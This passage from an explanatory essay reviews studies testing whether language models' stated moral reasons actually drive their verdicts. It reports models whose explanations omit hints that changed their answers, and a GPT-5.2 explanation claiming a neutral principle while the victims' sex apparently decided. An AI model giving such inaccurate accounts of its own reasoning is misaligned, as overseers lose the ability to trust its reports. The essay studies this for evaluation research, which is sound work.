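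Eighty-six per cent of the models' answers were at Stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues put only about 20 per cent of people at those stages. About half of people are at Stage 4. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, mostly gave answers at the highest stages. Asking the models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that models learn the style of high-stage reasoning because training rewards it.

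They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fit Stage 3 or 4. This would be the most direct evidence of a mismatch, but it is unclear what a Stage 4 choice is, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. Someone can defend stealing the drug for Heinz's wife, or refusing to steal it, at any stage. Reasons and choices were also strongly associated across all the models, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

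The models' answers also stayed at nearly the same stage from one dilemma to the next. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models weren't responding to the problems, but a stage is too coarse a measure to show that. An argument about a lifeboat and one about a broken promise can both appeal to rights and have nothing else in common.

Kasat and colleagues accept that their study can't establish what caused the choices, and that the result may be partly circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce. A more basic problem is that the quality of a stated reason doesn't show whether it affected the choice. The same limit applies to more favourable results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh them at least as well as human experts. This could be true even if the models' verdicts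 depended on something else.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

If a model writes its reasons after choosing, those reasons can't have produced the choice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared reasons written before the choice with reasons written after it. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model has to choose whom to save. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally.

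About 53 per cent of the models' reasons were about outcomes when they reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62 per cent when they decided first. In dilemmas with groups of different sizes, they saved the larger group 79 per cent of the time after reasoning and 64 per cent of the time when they decided first.

The models gave more reasons about outcomes while saving fewer people. These results can be consistent, because "she is a doctor and could help others" is also a reason about outcomes, and it can favour one doctor over five strangers. They also show that the order affects the decision as well as the explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar when they asked models to explain before judging a quarrel.

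Reasons that models gave before choosing also predicted their choices better than reasons they gave afterwards. For example, models that mentioned the number of lives more often before choosing also saved the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues suggest that reasoning written before a decision is more faithful. However, they compared whole models, so the result doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular choice.

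### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by planting a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added line that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 study that Kasat and colleagues cite, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often gave reasoning that left out what had influenced them.

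Models of this kind write out their reasoning at length, then write an answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines both texts in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had changed the model's answer.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In the working-out and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working-out | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

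Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. The written reasoning mentioned it much more often, but the study counted keywords that referred to the hint, and reasoning can mention a hint without stating that it decided the answer.

Estimates of how faithful a model's reasoning is can depend heavily on the measure used. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method classified 69.7 per cent of reasoning as faithful and another 82.6 per cent. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion, where the gap was 43 percentage points. Models also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is worrying for moral questions, because Kim and Flanigan found that just telling a model what most people think could change its moral answers.

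Training can make explanations more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model asked why Jordan did this might answer that Jordan wants to help. Suppose the researchers then change the sentence to "Jordan *secretly* stayed late". The model's explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, and leave it out if the added word doesn't change the answer.

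The score is the correlation, over many such cases, between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose the word changes the answer in 50 cases out of 100. If the explanation mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the score is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

If the explanation mentions the word in 25 cases of each kind, the score is 0, because a mention gives no information about whether the word mattered.

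Before training, two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored close to 0. Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the word only when it had mattered, and the score rose as high as 0.664. They also trained the models only to predict whether a word would change their answer. The models learned this quite well, but their explanations still left the word out. This resembles the early stages of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's account, where knowledge can be used for one task but not yet for others.

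The improvement didn't carry over well to other influences. After training on random words, Llama was only slightly better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, and Qwen was no better. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an example in which a different kind of training led a model to report this influence, though its answer still followed the user's opinion. The model gave reasons for answering yes, wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion, and then answered no.

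### Using a reason to predict the next verdict

Hints test whether an explanation leaves something out. An explanation can also be useful without being complete, if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models saw one of a model's answers and had to predict its answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

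gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent of the errors. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models, so explanations helped for every model, but even the best ones left almost two-thirds of the errors in place.

A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That seems the most likely reading, but the explanation still may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the model's general outlook could shape both the explanation and the answer.

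About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it was following a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. GPT-5.2 should have chosen to go straight on again under that principle, but it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, so the victims' sex seems to have decided the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

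This is one of Guarini's contrast cases, applied to a stated reason. It is only one example, and moral dilemmas were one of seven subjects in the study, which also covered heart disease and bank marketing. The features behind misleading explanations generally weren't sensitive ones such as race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think the models were mostly struggling to put complicated criteria into words, rather than hiding a bias.

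### Reading a category inside a model

Instead of relying on a model's stated reasons, researchers might be able to see what it is responding to by finding where its internal activity represents harm or fairness. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a category from that activity.

Jill's network shows why this isn't enough. Suppose it has another hidden unit, C, which is 1 if Jill is left-handed and 0 if she isn't, and the weight from C to the output is 0. A probe could read Jill's handedness from C perfectly, but C has no effect on the verdict. To find this out, someone has to intervene by changing the units' values. Changing C from 1 to 0 leaves every verdict the same. Changing B from 1 to 0 when Jill kills in self-defence changes the output from 1 to −1, so the verdict depends on B.

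Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral foundations in 14 models: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activity over stories about it and subtracted the average over other stories, which gave a direction in the model's state space. Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation tended to lie further along that direction, though sometimes only slightly. Later training altered the directions, but all five were already present in models that had only learned to predict text.

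Yu and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along each direction. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, scores for that foundation on a moral questionnaire rose or fell steadily with the strength of the push, so these directions can affect what a model does. But the questionnaire measures which values a model endorses in general. A model could endorse fairness more strongly without fairness starting to affect its verdict on any case.

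In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about each moral case in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time.

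The leading theory at a step most often had only about 35 of the 100 points, and the other four shared the rest, so a modest change of emphasis can count as a switch from one theory to another. The instructions also told the models to consider intentions at one step and several perspectives at the next, so some change would be expected from a model that followed them.

Huang and colleagues could read the mixture of theories from the activity of many layers of Llama and Qwen. However, they took the activity from the end of each written step, when the model had just produced the words used for scoring. The probe may therefore be detecting the text rather than what led the model to write it. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Steering strengthened this link in Qwen and removed it in Llama, but the comparison is uncertain because only the steered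 models ran in a compressed form.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) most clearly demonstrates the gap between what can be read from a model's internal activity and what the model uses. Shi asked three small models whether acts were acceptable, with each question mentioning either a rule or the act's effects on people. Shi then tested whether a probe could tell from a model's activity which kind of question it had received, and compared the probe with methods that used only the question's words. The comparison covered questions like those used in training and 32 newly written ones.

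| Method | Accuracy on familiar wording | Accuracy on new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 100% | 50% |
| Looking for chosen keywords | 88% | 75% |
| Probe of internal activity | 100% | 59% |

The probe's perfect score on familiar wording is unimpressive because counting words did just as well. On the new questions, the probe got 19 out of 32 right, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how someone frames a question, not that they have adopted a style of moral reasoning.

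Pushing one model's activity along the probe's direction changed its judgments about 2.3 times as much as pushing it in a random direction, but removing the direction had almost no selective effect. This suggests that the model didn't need the direction to make its judgments, even though adding it could shift them. The model might carry the same information elsewhere, as Shi suggests, or it might not normally use this direction much.

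A better intervention would copy part of a model's activity from one version of a case into another, such as from a version of Jill's killing where a shove would have been enough into one where it wouldn't. This avoids pushing the activity to values that never occur naturally. If the verdict changed, and copying other parts didn't change it, the verdict would depend on information in the copied part. None of these three studies asked a model why it had reached a verdict and then altered its internal representation of that reason.

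### Taking the stated reason away

A simpler test is to remove the stated reason from the case and ask the model again, which researchers can do even when they can't see the model's internal activity. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) calls a decision-maker "self-faithful" if changing the conditions it identifies as pivotal changes its decision. If a doctor rejects a patient for a trial only because the trial is for stage IV cancer, the doctor should accept the patient once the cancer reaches stage IV.

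Suppose a model judges that Jill did wrong and gives as its reason that a shove would have stopped Jack. Researchers could run three versions of the case 20 times each:

| Version | "Wrong" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| A shove would have stopped Jack, who was wearing a green coat | 18 |
| A shove would not have stopped him | 4 |
| A shove would have stopped him, and the coat is not mentioned | 17 |

In these invented results, removing the stated reason changes 14 verdicts and removing the coat, an irrelevant detail, changes one, so the stated reason affected the verdicts. The coat serves as a control because any edit might change a model's verdicts. If removing the stated reason had left the count at 17, the model would have reached the same verdict without that reason.

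That wouldn't prove that the reason had no effect. If the case also mentioned that Jill had planned the killing for weeks, either fact alone might be enough to condemn her, and removing only one would leave the verdict unchanged. Researchers would have to remove each fact separately and then both together. As with the two hangings, it would also help to ask *how* wrong the act was.

Particularists would notice that the test can show that a feature mattered in one case, but not what role it played or whether it will matter in the next. If a model says Jill should lend Jack her car because she promised to, removing the promise should change the verdict, and so should adding that Jack got the promise by threatening her. In Dancy's terms, though, the promise is a reason, while the absence of a threat is an enabler.

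*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on questions of fact, such as which of two films had the director who died later. A model chose an option and gave a reason for rejecting another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for rejecting one film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death to that profile, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

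In one set of 387 questions, only the relevant sentence made the model switch on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant one did on 7. This favours the view that stated reasons have some influence on judgments, though the two sentences had the same effect on most of the questions. With three other models, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The strongest result concerned which options the model had mentioned, rather than the content of its reason. In a set of questions with six options, Rastogi found that adding an irrelevant sentence to an option made the model switch to it more often if the model had rejected that option by name than if it hadn't mentioned it. Without the irrelevant sentences as a control, Rastogi could easily have mistaken some of this effect for a response to the missing fact.

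Nobody has yet published an equally careful version for moral verdicts, but a small example suggests what one might find. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares moral ratings of people who pay off their debts before buying things for themselves with ratings of people who pay off their debts before buying food for their children. Human participants' average rating fell from 2.56 in the first case to −0.32 in the second, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.7 to 3.81. If the model had explained its first rating by praising the person's self-denial, its second rating would count against that explanation, because in the second case the children go without.

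### What is harder to test in people

If a researcher asks someone to judge Jill, then removes the shove and asks again, the person remembers their first answer. They may change it because they can tell what the researcher is testing, or keep it to seem consistent. Psychologists usually avoid this by giving different versions to different groups, which shows what influenced people on average but not what decided any one person's answer. A model can answer each version with no memory of the others. When Rastogi repeated 1,264 questions without editing them, the models made the same choice every time, so a change after an edit had to come from the edit.

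Researchers also have far more access to the inside of a model than to a person's brain, because they can record all of the model's activity, change one part and then restore it. The closest equivalent in Churchland's evidence about people is brain damage, such as that of the patient EVR, whose surgery affected several abilities at once and was irreversible.

But results about people stay useful for longer than results about models. Cushman's 2006 findings are still informative, while developers replace a model within months, and the new one may give different explanations. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem, so on famous dilemmas they may repeat reasons that people have given for the same verdict. This is a good reason to use new cases, although many people also know the trolley problem.

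The existing figures don't show whether people or models give more accurate reasons. Hall's participants defended answers that the experimenters had secretly reversed, while the models in the hint studies failed to mention hints that had influenced them. These are different failures, and a low rate of one is weak evidence about the other. It is also unclear whether a model can give a reason in good faith, as confabulation requires.

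A fair comparison would give people and models the same new cases and ask each for a verdict and a reason. Researchers would then remove each stated reason, or an irrelevant detail, and show the edited cases to fresh runs of the models and to people who hadn't seen the originals. This would test the models' reasons case by case but people's reasons only on average, because the people who judged the edited cases would not be the ones who gave the reasons.
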